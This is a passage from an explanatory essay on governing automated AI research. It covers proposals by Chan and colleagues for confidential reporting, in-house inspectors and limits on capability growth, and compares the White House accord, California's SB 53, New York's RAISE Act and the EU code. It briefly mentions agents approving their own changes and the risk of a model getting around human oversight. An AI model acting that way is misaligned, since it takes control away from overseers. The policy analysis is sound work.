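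These figures would help economists settle several questions they now guess at, including whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop. Reporting them to officials in confidence would also avoid some of the danger in the race model, where teams take more risks when they learn how close their rivals are.

A company could still leave important information out of its reports, so Chan and colleagues also suggest independent evaluations before a company uses a new model internally, or inspectors who work inside the company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations inspectors at American nuclear plants. An inspector at an AI company could notice that it had started to let agents approve their own changes, which might never appear in a quarterly report.

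Beyond transparency, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require working safeguards before a company expands automated research, or limit how much AI's abilities may increase within a given period. Governments could also prepare ways to verify international agreements and to pause particular research workloads in a data centre. A binding limit would change the incentives for the firm in the opening example, because its rivals would have to stop too. But Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse such powers, for instance by slowing every company except one it favours. Delay would also postpone the benefits of AI.

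Senior people from OpenAI and Anthropic co-wrote the paper, though they signed as individuals and their companies may oppose particular rules. Their involvement is consistent with managers wanting a restraint that applies to all companies but being unwilling to accept one that applies only to their own.

The American government has so far chosen something much weaker. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. An auditor may still make a company more careful by raising the chance that others learn of a lapse. But the accord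 gives a company no assurance that its rivals will slow down, and Trump promised on the same day never to "stifle" AI.

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their AI internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send summaries of those assessments to the state's emergency office, normally every three months. The law does not limit the pace of their research or require them to report how much AI speeds it up. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, and Anthropic took in about that much every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

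New York's RAISE Act, another law on frontier developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Chan and colleagues find that each existing framework either covers internal AI research inadequately or does not specify which indicators a company must report. A company could therefore comply with all of them and cross the threshold without having to tell a regulator how fast its research had become.
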